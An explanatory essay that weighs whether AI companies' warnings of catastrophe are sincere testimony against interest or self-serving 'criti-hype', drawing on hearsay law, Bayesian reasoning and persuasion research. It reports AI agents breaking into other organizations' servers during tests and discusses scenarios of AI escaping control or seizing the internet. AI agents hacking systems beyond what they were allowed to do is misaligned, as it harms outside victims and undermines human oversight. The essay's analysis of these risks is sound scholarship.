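# AI Developers' Warnings of Catastrophe: Testimony Against Interest or Criti-hype?

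## What do AI developers warn of, and why are their motives disputed?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Their chief executives have signed public statements, written long essays and, in September 2026, addressed the UN Security Council about the danger. Some people give these warnings extra weight because businesses rarely criticize their own products. Others see them as advertising, or as an attempt to get rules that would suit the companies. The disagreement goes back to at least 2023 and intensified greatly in the autumn of 2026, when two of the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

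The three developers that matter most here are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three sell access to AI models, which are programs that learn from vast quantities of text and other data and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Increasingly, they sell these models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Customers pay by subscription or by how much they use. Investors hope for very large future returns. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, ahead of its stock market listing, was talking of a $30 trillion market.

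Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press explainer by Alex Veiga published by ABC7 New York, describes two kinds of scenario. In one, an AI improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence, far exceeding human ability, and ends up controlling people. In the other, people use AI to cause the catastrophe. A hostile state or a criminal group, for example, might use it to create and spread a disease that kills most of humanity. Veiga wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable these fears are. The worry about control is much older than the AI companies. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would one day take control from humans.

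### One sentence in May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the heads of all three companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among more than 350 signatories, who held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

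Many of the other signatories had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed, are two of the most cited computer scientists alive and hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had joined, so the industry was not united even then.

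Signing the sentence committed developers to little, because it named no law, deadline or limit on anyone's research. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a voluntary six-month pause in development. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) pointed out that executives from the major AI companies had not signed that letter. Elon Musk did sign it, but he was soon reported to be backing his own competitor to ChatGPT.

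### September 2026

When the dispute resumed, both the warnings and the incidents behind them had become more specific. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during an internal test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations, also during testing. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew worldwide attention.

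Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he did not propose that they stop training them (Amodei, 2026). First, he wrote, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. Second, the Hugging Face break-in seemed to him a small version of something worse. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and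 democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman responded the same weekend that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation, and that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be." On September 23 he and Amodei both briefed the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Altman's view that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that a company should train a model only if it can make a strong case that people will keep control of it. The two main dangers he named were that people lose their say over the future to AI and that AI gives a small number of people too much power. Bengio, who does not sell AI models, gave a warning at least as strong as either executive's, telling the council that the dangers were "real and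 imminent," according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

There were obvious reasons to suspect the companies' motives. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so after they called for a slower pace. A few days later, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. Her story, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointed to the US midterm elections and the money that the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been asking for regulation for years. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models.

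On December 1, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again asked Washington to impose his proposed rules on every frontier company, and that the appeal got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Two readings of the same words

The case for believing the developers is that they have something to lose by warning the public. A company that says its product may kill everyone gives customers a reason to hesitate and legislators a reason to step in. Few people would do that without believing it, and the developers see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders never see. On this view, their warnings are testimony against interest, meaning statements that are more credible because the speaker could expect to lose by making them. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a similar argument in 2023. "When have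 you ever heard of tech entrepreneurs" talking about their own work in such terms, she asked, as quoted in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’*. As for why they didn't simply stop building it, she thought competitive pressure kept them going.

People who distrust these warnings point out that AI companies need enormous sums now and seek them largely on the promise of a technology more powerful than any before it. Anyone who believes that AI might end civilization already believes it is that powerful. So the warning makes the product look more impressive and may not harm the speaker's interests. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for this sort of criticism, which relies on exaggerated claims about a technology and spreads them further.

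Amodei could have published the same essay in the same week whether he was sincere or cynical. The wording of the warnings is therefore very weak evidence of developers' motives. Judging those motives requires looking at what developers lose by issuing the warnings and at how they behave.

### Advertising, distraction and protective rules

Critics often combine three charges into one complaint. Each charge involves a different audience, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

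The most familiar criticism is that warnings of danger serve as advertising. Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote in 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails." He thinks the warnings help the sale "intentional or not," so his argument holds even if nobody is lying, and he allows that the risk may be real. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argued that doom stories earn press coverage and impress investors.

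Serazio's own research fits the argument a little awkwardly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. If frightening claims help sell AI, they probably appeal more to investors than to someone choosing an AI assistant for the office. There is better evidence for a milder version of the charge, that the warnings advertise a company's caution, whether or not they also advertise the power of its product. At the Security Council, Amodei followed his remark about a risk to humanity by saying that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks.

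The distraction argument is that warnings of catastrophe take up the limited attention of journalists and legislators. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. Burke's story listed other subjects that the companies might be glad to avoid: the environmental cost of data centers, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking incidents. The last does not fit Amodei well, because he built his essay around a hacking incident. That incident was mainly his rival's, but he acknowledged that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic.

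The third charge is that developers warn of danger to get rules that protect them from competition. In 2023 the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might have something to do with executives' requests for more regulation. The Los Angeles Times, which reported his remark, compared this to the way Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. Critics of Altman's early proposal for licensing said that it could in practice give a few companies a monopoly. These critics fear what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself and not the public, and raising rivals' costs, in which a company supports a rule that burdens it because the rule burdens competitors more. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic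 to stay on top*, applied the idea to Anthropic, which in her view needs the "effective oligopoly" in AI to last unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

Amodei's essay offers some support for this charge. He wants governments to require other companies to do what Anthropic already does voluntarily, and he writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Karpf added that Anthropic was then winning the race, and a slower race tends to favor the leader. But a company that sincerely feared the technology would ask for much the same thing, since a developer that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a less careful one. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in the established companies.

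The charges also conflict. A company that only wants to distract legislators from today's harms would not want them to pass strict laws about tomorrow's, while a company that wants rules that protect its business needs legislators to act. Warnings can also succeed as advertising to investors while failing as lobbying. This was roughly the situation in late September 2026, with stock market listings on the way and President Trump calling the talk of danger a "HOAX."

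### Sincerity, accuracy and policy

Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether developers believe their own warnings, whether sincere developers are likely to be right, and whether the policies they propose are good.

Karpf and Noah both object to AI companies shaping their own oversight, and neither objection depends on whether Amodei is sincere. In his response to Amodei, Karpf, a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and strongly agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He still rejected the idea that Amodei should set the pace, because he did not want the industry to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly argued that the country needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

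Sincerity and accuracy separate just as easily. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), did not doubt that the insiders who warn of extinction believe what they say. He thinks they are wrong. A language model, in his account, has no more inner goals than a thermostat has. Researchers see a regular pattern in what it produces, describe the pattern as a goal, and then slip into treating that description as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. This is an argument about AI, and it stands or falls without any help from the finances of Anthropic. (It may well fall. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers, whatever the right word is for what drove them.)

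So evidence about developers' motives mainly helps us judge whether their warnings are sincere. It helps us judge whether the warnings are accurate only to the extent that sincere insiders know something the rest of us do not, and it helps even less in judging policy. Outside evaluators inside AI companies could catch ordinary security failures, so they might be worth having even if extinction were impossible. Even if the danger were exactly as Amodei describes it, a licensing law that entrenched three companies might be a bad law.

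### What counts as an interest

For the purpose of judging testimony, an interest is anything the speaker stands to gain or lose by making a statement or by having others believe it. Critics of AI developers usually have money in mind, and a lot of it is at stake, but interests can also be non-financial.

Status is an obvious motive other than money. Seymour reads the extinction warnings partly as a claim by AI researchers that their own work is the most important there could be, and a person could enjoy that thought without owning any shares. Ideology is another motive. Seymour traces Amodei's views to the circle around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement took extinction by AI seriously long before ChatGPT. The fear helped to justify the founding of OpenAI in 2015, on the reasoning that conscientious people should build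 the technology before others did. Someone who has built a career on that reasoning has a lot to lose by concluding that the danger was never there.

Legal risk mostly discourages such warnings. If an executive says publicly that a product could cause mass death, anyone who later sues over harm from it can use the statement as evidence. Agreements to slow down are also legally risky, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

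The same warning can thus improve a speaker's standing and threaten their legal position, so calling it "against interest" means judging that the harm to the speaker outweighs the benefit. The drawback of defining interest this broadly is that everyone has some interest in what they say. Pointing to one therefore doesn't discredit a speaker unless the critic also shows how large it is and in which direction it would bias them.

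People who dismiss the danger may also have interests at stake. Trump has struck deals with Silicon Valley firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. David Sacks, who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's skeptical essay with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares arguing that the threat is real, and let only paying subscribers read either in full.

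## Why is a statement that costs its speaker something better evidence?

Courts have long had to decide how far to trust statements that people make against their own interests. An English court ruled on one in 1808, and American federal courts now have a written rule for them. The reasoning behind that rule helps explain why a warning that hurts the company giving it might deserve extra weight, and which parts of the warning deserve it.

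### The hearsay exception

Hearsay is a report of what somebody said outside court, offered as proof that what they said is true. American courts usually refuse to hear it. In her majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor listed the dangers: the absent speaker might have lied, misperceived the events or misremembered them, and the listener might have misunderstood. In court, the oath, the chance to observe the witness and above all cross-examination help to expose these faults.

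Rule 804(b)(3) of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence* allows a hearsay statement as evidence if it was so contrary to the speaker's property or financial interests, or so likely to expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person in their position would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable, for instance because they have died or refuse to testify. Justice O'Connor thought it was common sense that people tend not to make such statements unless they believe them, and that this held for "even reasonable people who are not especially honest." A judge who applies the rule doesn't need to know whether the speaker has a good character, because the harm the statement could do to the speaker makes a lie unlikely.

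The rule is narrower than the everyday idea. The damage must be foreseeable when the speaker makes the statement, and damage to reputation doesn't count. In a criminal case, a confession by someone outside the courtroom also needs support from other circumstances. Since an amendment in December 2024, judges have had to weigh any independent evidence for or against such a confession. According to the committee note in *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, they must also consider the confession's timing and spontaneity and the speaker's likely motivations.

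Amodei and Altman are alive and often talk to the press, so nobody needs a hearsay exception to hear from them. But hardly anyone who reads Amodei's essay can put him under oath or cross-examine him, so for most readers he is in effect an absent witness.

### Nineteen kilograms of cocaine

In *Williamson*, the speaker mixed damaging admissions with claims that may have helped him. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. Harris told Donald Walton, a federal drug agent, that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he was supposed to leave it at a certain dumpster. When Walton began to arrange a delivery under police control, Harris said he couldn't let him do that and admitted he had made up the dumpster. He now said he was driving the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been ahead of him in another rental car and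 had turned back in time to see the open trunk.

Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even with immunity and a court order. The trial judge let Walton repeat what Harris had told him, reasoning that Harris had been confessing to a crime, and Williamson was convicted.

The Supreme Court vacated the judgment that had upheld the conviction. Under its reading of the rule, a court must consider each remark in a confession separately and admit only those that incriminate the speaker. When Harris said he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase, he gave up his only real defense, so that remark qualified. Naming Williamson did little to incriminate Harris and may even have helped him, because minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders. A claim is no more credible because it accompanies a confession, since, as O'Connor observed,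 an effective way to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth," and self-damaging truth is especially persuasive.

None of this means Harris was lying about Williamson. The luggage bore the initials of Williamson's sister, and the rental agreement listed Williamson as a driver. These facts would have been equally good evidence against Williamson if Harris had said nothing.

The justices disagreed about how well anyone can separate the self-incriminating parts of a confession from the rest. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three others, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so admitting his part added little to the case against him, and his admissions were too closely intertwined with his attempt to shift the blame. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by two others, would have admitted more. He thought a court should usually hear the statements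 surrounding a damaging admission, unless they were so self-serving as to be unreliable or the speaker had a strong motive to win favorable treatment.

Kennedy also described three positions in a long-running quarrel among legal scholars. John Henry Wigmore would have accepted every fact in a statement against the speaker's interest, because the circumstances suggested that the speaker was sincere. Charles McCormick would have accepted the damaging parts and some neutral context, but was doubtful about anything self-serving. A third scholar, Jefferson, would have accepted only the damaging fact itself, and Kennedy thought the Court had in effect adopted Jefferson's position.

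### Taking a warning apart

Suppose the head of an AI company says, "Our model is very powerful, it may escape control, so license its makers." People who call this testimony against interest tend to treat it the way Wigmore would have, as a single statement that is credible throughout because it hurts the speaker. The Supreme Court's method gives a different result for each part.

"Our model is very powerful" deserves no extra weight, because any seller would like customers and investors to believe it. "It may escape control" is the part that could hurt the developer, since it gives customers a reason to hesitate and a future plaintiff something to quote. If any part of the warning deserves extra weight, this one does. "So license its makers" is a proposal, not a report of fact, so the speaker's sincerity can't make it right. If licenses would keep out competitors, it is also the part most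 like Harris's naming of Williamson.

The first two parts are harder to separate than this suggests. A model could hardly escape its makers' control in a way that threatened anyone without being powerful, so someone who accepts the admission must also accept much of the boast. *Williamson* had no such link, since Harris could know what was in the suitcases without the contents belonging to Williamson. The link lets a dishonest seller boast while appearing to confess, so the second part counts as an admission only if it harms the speaker more than the boast inside it helps. Ginsburg had a similar worry about statements too intertwined to sort.

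The cost also depends on how specific an admission is. "May escape control" commits the speaker to very little. Anthropic's disclosure of its own models' break-ins in July 2026 gave critics particular events and victims who might sue. By the Court's method, Amodei's acknowledgment of such incidents in his September essay earns more credit than his account of what happened at OpenAI, although it probably cost less than the original disclosure. (The break-in at Hugging Face needs no credit from Amodei in any case, because OpenAI had revealed it.)

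### How much better?

A judge has to either admit a statement or exclude it, but a reader can weigh it by degree. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning would be from a speaker who believes in the danger than from one who doesn't. The reader multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere, as estimated before the warning, by this ratio to get the new odds. Someone who began at even odds, or 50%, and then heard a warning with a ratio of 4 would end at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

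The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe no actual company, and other numbers would be as easy to defend.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if they believe in the danger | Chance of warning if they don't | Ratio for a warning | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Loses by warning | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Gains by warning | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
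| Equally likely to lose or gain | 0.675 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 0.51 |

The speaker who loses by warning is only half as likely as the neutral speaker to warn when they believe in the danger, because the expected loss deters some sincere people. Their warning is still five times stronger as evidence than the neutral speaker's, almost entirely because hardly anyone in their position would give it without believing it. The speaker who gains by warning would almost certainly warn if they were worried, but would quite likely warn anyway. From even odds, a warning raises the chance that the speaker is sincere to about 95% if they lose by it and about 58% if they gain.

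Most people who hear an AI executive's warning don't know which of these speakers they are listening to. Finding out whether developers gain or lose by warning takes evidence about investors, customers and laws. Until that evidence is in, a listener might think the two equally likely. The correct method is then to average the chances of a warning before dividing. A speaker who believes in the danger warns with a chance of (0.40 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.675, and one who doesn't warns with a chance of (0.02 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.36, so the ratio is 0.675 / 0.36, or about 1.9. Averaging the two ratios, 20 and 1.4, would give more than 10 and make the warning look like much stronger evidence than it is.

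It is so low because most warnings, sincere or not, come from speakers who gain by them. A listener who was undecided about both the speaker's sincerity and the speaker's interests should conclude, on hearing the warning, that there is about an 80% chance the speaker gains by it. With these numbers, the warning would count as much as a neutral person's only if the listener had been about 85% sure beforehand that the speaker loses by giving it. So to give developers' warnings the force of testimony against interest, an argument has to show that they are very likely hurting themselves, not just that they might be.

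Still, even the speaker who gains has a ratio above 1. A motive to warn makes the warning weaker evidence of belief, and at the extreme worthless, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of disbelief. For that, people who believed in the danger would have to be less likely to warn than people who didn't, and a profit from warning gives no reason to expect this. If a critic shows that AI companies profit from frightening people, we have grounds to ignore what the companies say about the danger, but we would need a separate argument to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

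Silence is informative too, and the pattern is roughly reversed. If warning is costly, many sincere people keep quiet, so silence is only weak evidence that someone isn't worried. If warning is profitable, silence is striking. A speaker who passes up the benefit probably doesn't believe in the danger: from even odds, the chance that they do falls to about 14%. Meta's leaders, for example, stayed off the extinction statement of May 2023. Someone who thinks such statements are good marketing should take Meta's absence as fairly good evidence that its leaders were unconvinced. Someone who thinks they are costly should read much less into it. (Signing is not quite the same as warning, and a company could have other reasons to stay off a list.)

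This also means critics can't treat warning and failing to warn as equally damning. If we learn almost nothing when a company that gains by warning issues a warning, we must learn a good deal when it doesn't.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Everything so far concerns whether speakers believe what they say. Inferring that the danger is real takes another step, and strong evidence that speakers believe in a danger can still be weak evidence that it exists.

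In the same invented example, suppose that people in the speaker's position come to believe in the danger with a chance of 0.7 if it is real and 0.35 if it isn't. Their belief is then some evidence of the danger, since it is twice as likely if the danger is real (0.7 / 0.35 = 2). Proof of sincerity can't strengthen the evidence beyond that, so even if a perfect lie detector showed that the speaker meant every word, the ratio for the danger itself would be only 2.

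An actual warning does slightly worse, because some doubt about sincerity remains. For the speaker who loses by warning, the calculation has to count both sincere and insincere warnings in each world:

- If the danger is real, the chance of a warning is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.286.
- If it isn't, the chance is 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.153.

The ratio is about 1.9, down from 20. The same calculation for the speaker who gains by warning gives 0.875 / 0.7875, or about 1.1, down from 1.4. The costly warning was nearly fifteen times as strong as the profitable one as evidence of sincerity, but it is less than twice as strong as evidence of danger. A person who initially saw a 10% chance that the danger was real would raise that to about 17% after the costly warning and to 11% after the profitable one. The lie detector would raise it to 18%.

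The ceiling of 2 is as arbitrary as the other numbers, and the results depend heavily on it. If the speakers' beliefs followed the facts more closely, with a 0.9 chance of believing in the danger when it is real and a 0.1 chance when it isn't, the ceiling would be 9. The ratio would then be about 6.2 for a costly warning and about 1.3 for a profitable one. Sincerity therefore matters a lot only when the speaker is in a position to know whether the danger is real.

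Harris was in a position to know, because he had driven the car. The hearsay exception works best for facts like this, where the speaker could hardly be mistaken and the main worry is lying. Some of what AI developers say is similar. If a company reports that its agents broke into another company's servers, its engineers can check the records, and a sincere report is very probably true. But when Amodei says that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, he is forecasting something that has never happened. He may have better information than outsiders do, but he could be sincere and still judge badly.

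The official notes to the rule give one reason to put the ceiling higher. As Kennedy quoted them, people seldom damage themselves with a statement "unless satisfied for good reason" that it is true. The prospect of harm may therefore both deter liars and make honest speakers check their facts before speaking. An executive who is about to alarm customers and regulators has reason to ask the company's researchers whether they are sure.

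The history of the AI companies is a reason to give their leaders' warnings less weight, because the fear of catastrophe is older than today's models. If the companies attracted people who were already convinced of the danger, their leaders might well believe in it whatever the models turned out to do. Even a sincere belief is no evidence about whether the danger is real if the person would hold it either way. The same applies to executives who joined the industry because they were sure that AI was safe.

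The example is simplified in a way that tends to understate the case for the developers. In it, the danger affects what they say only through what they believe. A dangerous technology would probably also produce incidents, test results and alarmed employees, and these would be evidence in their own right, as the initials on the luggage were.

### How people judge speakers who have something at stake

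Psychologists have tested whether ordinary listeners reason in a similar way. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with an argument from either a criminal or a prosecutor for giving law enforcement more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would benefit him. When he argued for stronger enforcement he was very persuasive, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* also recounts, and did about as well as the prosecutor. His character was equally bad in both cases, so the difference came from whether the argument served his interest.

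Newspaper endorsements show a similar effect outside the laboratory. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight, in *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), compared American voters' intentions before and after newspapers endorsed presidential candidates in 2000 and 2004. Endorsements increased support for the endorsed candidate, but by less when readers could have predicted them. An endorsement of the Democrat from a left-leaning paper swayed fewer people than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper, and the same held in reverse for Republicans. An endorsement against a paper's leaning doesn't necessarily hurt the paper, but editors are unlikely to make one unless they mean it, and the likelihood ratio depends on that.

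A more exact account comes from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. They model a speaker who recommends an action and a listener who has to decide how much to believe. The speaker cares about a weighted mixture of the listener's reward and their own:

R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

Here R_L(a) is what the listener gets from action a, and R_S(a) is what the speaker gets if the listener takes it. The weight λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic). The speaker tends to choose statements that would lead a trusting listener to an action with a high joint reward. A warier listener knows this and infers from the statement what rewards would have led the speaker to choose it.

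If the listener knows that the speaker earns a large commission, the commission is enough to explain the recommendation, so the listener has less reason to think the product is good. Statisticians call this "explaining away." In the researchers' simulations, a listener who was certain that the speaker was selfish learned nothing from the recommendation, while one who was certain that the speaker was altruistic believed it whether or not there was a commission.

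To test the model, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 American adults to imagine that someone had recommended a credit card. The adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card on a seven-point scale for each combination. They rated it higher when they considered the adviser more altruistic, and lower when the adviser stood to benefit. With a stranger, ratings fell below the neutral point, so some people apparently took a paid recommendation as a sign that the card was bad.

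Treating a claim as evidence for its opposite goes further than discounting it. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) contrasted two mathematical treatments of an unreliable source. In one, the source's claims are no better than a coin flip, so a sensible listener ignores them. In the other, a source can be so unreliable that its claims are evidence for the opposite, as when a used-car dealer insists that one car is better than another. The second treatment makes sense if the dealer earns more by selling the worse car. It fits AI warnings only if developers have some reason to warn more when the danger is absent, and a general wish for publicity isn't such a reason.

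Collins and colleagues also found that people trusted a claim more when it came from a reliable source, and trusted the source less after it made a claim they found unlikely, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Listeners who already consider extinction by AI absurd will therefore tend to trust an executive less for warning of it, while those who find it plausible will tend to trust the same executive more. Both groups can be reasoning properly, yet they may end up disagreeing more about the executive's honesty without having learned anything about the executive's finances.

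The larger follow-up to the credit card experiment, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), added recommendations from real estate agents and doctors. Among 626 participants, larger incentives for the adviser again reduced trust, but less so when participants saw the adviser as benevolent. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at between 0.94 and 0.99. But a much cruder rule, subtracting the adviser's incentive from their benevolence, explained about as much of the variation in individual answers as the model did. On this evidence alone, people might have been reasoning carefully about motives or simply trusting paid advisers less.

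A second experiment, with 555 other participants, tested the two explanations against each other by making the adviser's reward rise and fall with the listener's. In one scenario the two people split the referral bonus equally, and in another the drug company paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Under the crude rule, a bigger payment should still reduce trust. Instead, people trusted the better-paid adviser more, as the model predicted, and the crude rule's predictions were negatively correlated with participants' answers in all three scenarios. The researchers had explained the shared rewards beforehand and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them, so the result applies to people who understood how the payments worked, whereas many members of the public have had no such explanation of how AI companies make money.

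These experiments fit the profitable half of the table better than the costly half. The credit card bonus could fall to zero but not below, so no adviser lost money by giving advice. The 1966 criminal is closer to a speaker who acts against his own interest, but he was only arguing for a policy that would have hurt him, not admitting to a crime. The participants also knew exactly how large each bonus was, whereas an outsider has to estimate what an AI company gains from a warning.

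The result about shared rewards bears on the complaint that AI executives have a stake in what they say. A speaker with a stake can still be trustworthy if the speaker and the listener win and lose together. Extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, so they share the public's interest in avoiding it. But a licensing law could enrich an established company whether or not the danger is real, just as an adviser collects an ordinary referral bonus even if the card is terrible.

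## What is criti-hype, and does it describe developers' warnings?

A speaker's incentives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Lee Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype began with what critics of technology were claiming and whether they had checked it, rather than with their incentives. He wasn't writing about AI executives, and the meaning of his term changed considerably before people applied it to them.

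### The essay of February 2021

Vinsel, a historian of technology, published *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype* on the blogging site Medium. He aimed it at journalists and academics who write critically about new technologies. He thought too many of them accepted sellers' claims that a product would change everything, and merely predicted that the change would be terrible instead of wonderful.

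One of Vinsel's examples was Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* argues that companies such as Google and Facebook use personal data to predict and change people's behavior. Another was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Zuboff and several former technology company employees describe how social media steers its users. Vinsel objected that neither offered good evidence that the techniques worked as well as claimed. Companies that sell advertising naturally say they can change what people do, and critics who sound horrified by the claim are still repeating it. The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same point about Meta. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts how Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors.

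Vinsel thought that this kind of criticism did harm by lending sellers credibility, because even their opponents vouch for the product, and by drawing attention away from existing problems. The historian David C. Brock calls the imagined problems "wishful worries." Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) quotes a definition of these as problems we would be lucky to have, unlike the "actual agonies" that people already suffer.

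Emotion recognition software, which is supposed to read people's feelings from their faces, shows how this could lead to a bad law. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma (2024) pointed out in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* that a law based on this fear might ban the software at protests and leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also endorse the manufacturers' claim that the software works, which Sharma rejects, citing psychological research on facial expressions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act similarly focused on mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners shifted attention to the harm that inaccurate systems were already doing, and the final law banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, though it exempted some police uses.

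Merkley had no software to sell. In its original sense, criti-hype is something that outsiders do for a company without being paid.

### How the word came to be used of sellers

Doctorow was applying the label to AI by March 2023, when he tagged *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* with it and predicted that people would one day feel silly about their "autocomplete worship." That same year, Vinsel wrote about AI for business leaders in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He compared Sam Altman, who had said that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined, with the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He found them "united in promoting feverish visions of the future." But he treated them as two camps, boosters and critics,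 and described Altman, not the institute, as having "considerable skin in the game."

The extinction statement of May 30, 2023 did not fit that division, because the boosters signed it. A Popular Science news story that day, *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, listed what critics considered the real harms, including exploited labor and stolen data. Vinsel then appeared on a VICE podcast, *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all*, which Virginia Tech dates to June 20. The introduction listed technologies that could supposedly ruin us all and added that this is "what people tell you when they're selling something." Those were the program's words, not Vinsel's, but they clearly show the new use, in which the critic is also the seller.

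Some critics of the warnings didn't go that far. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allowed that people who feared extinction might have reached that view in good faith, while others with different intentions exploited them.

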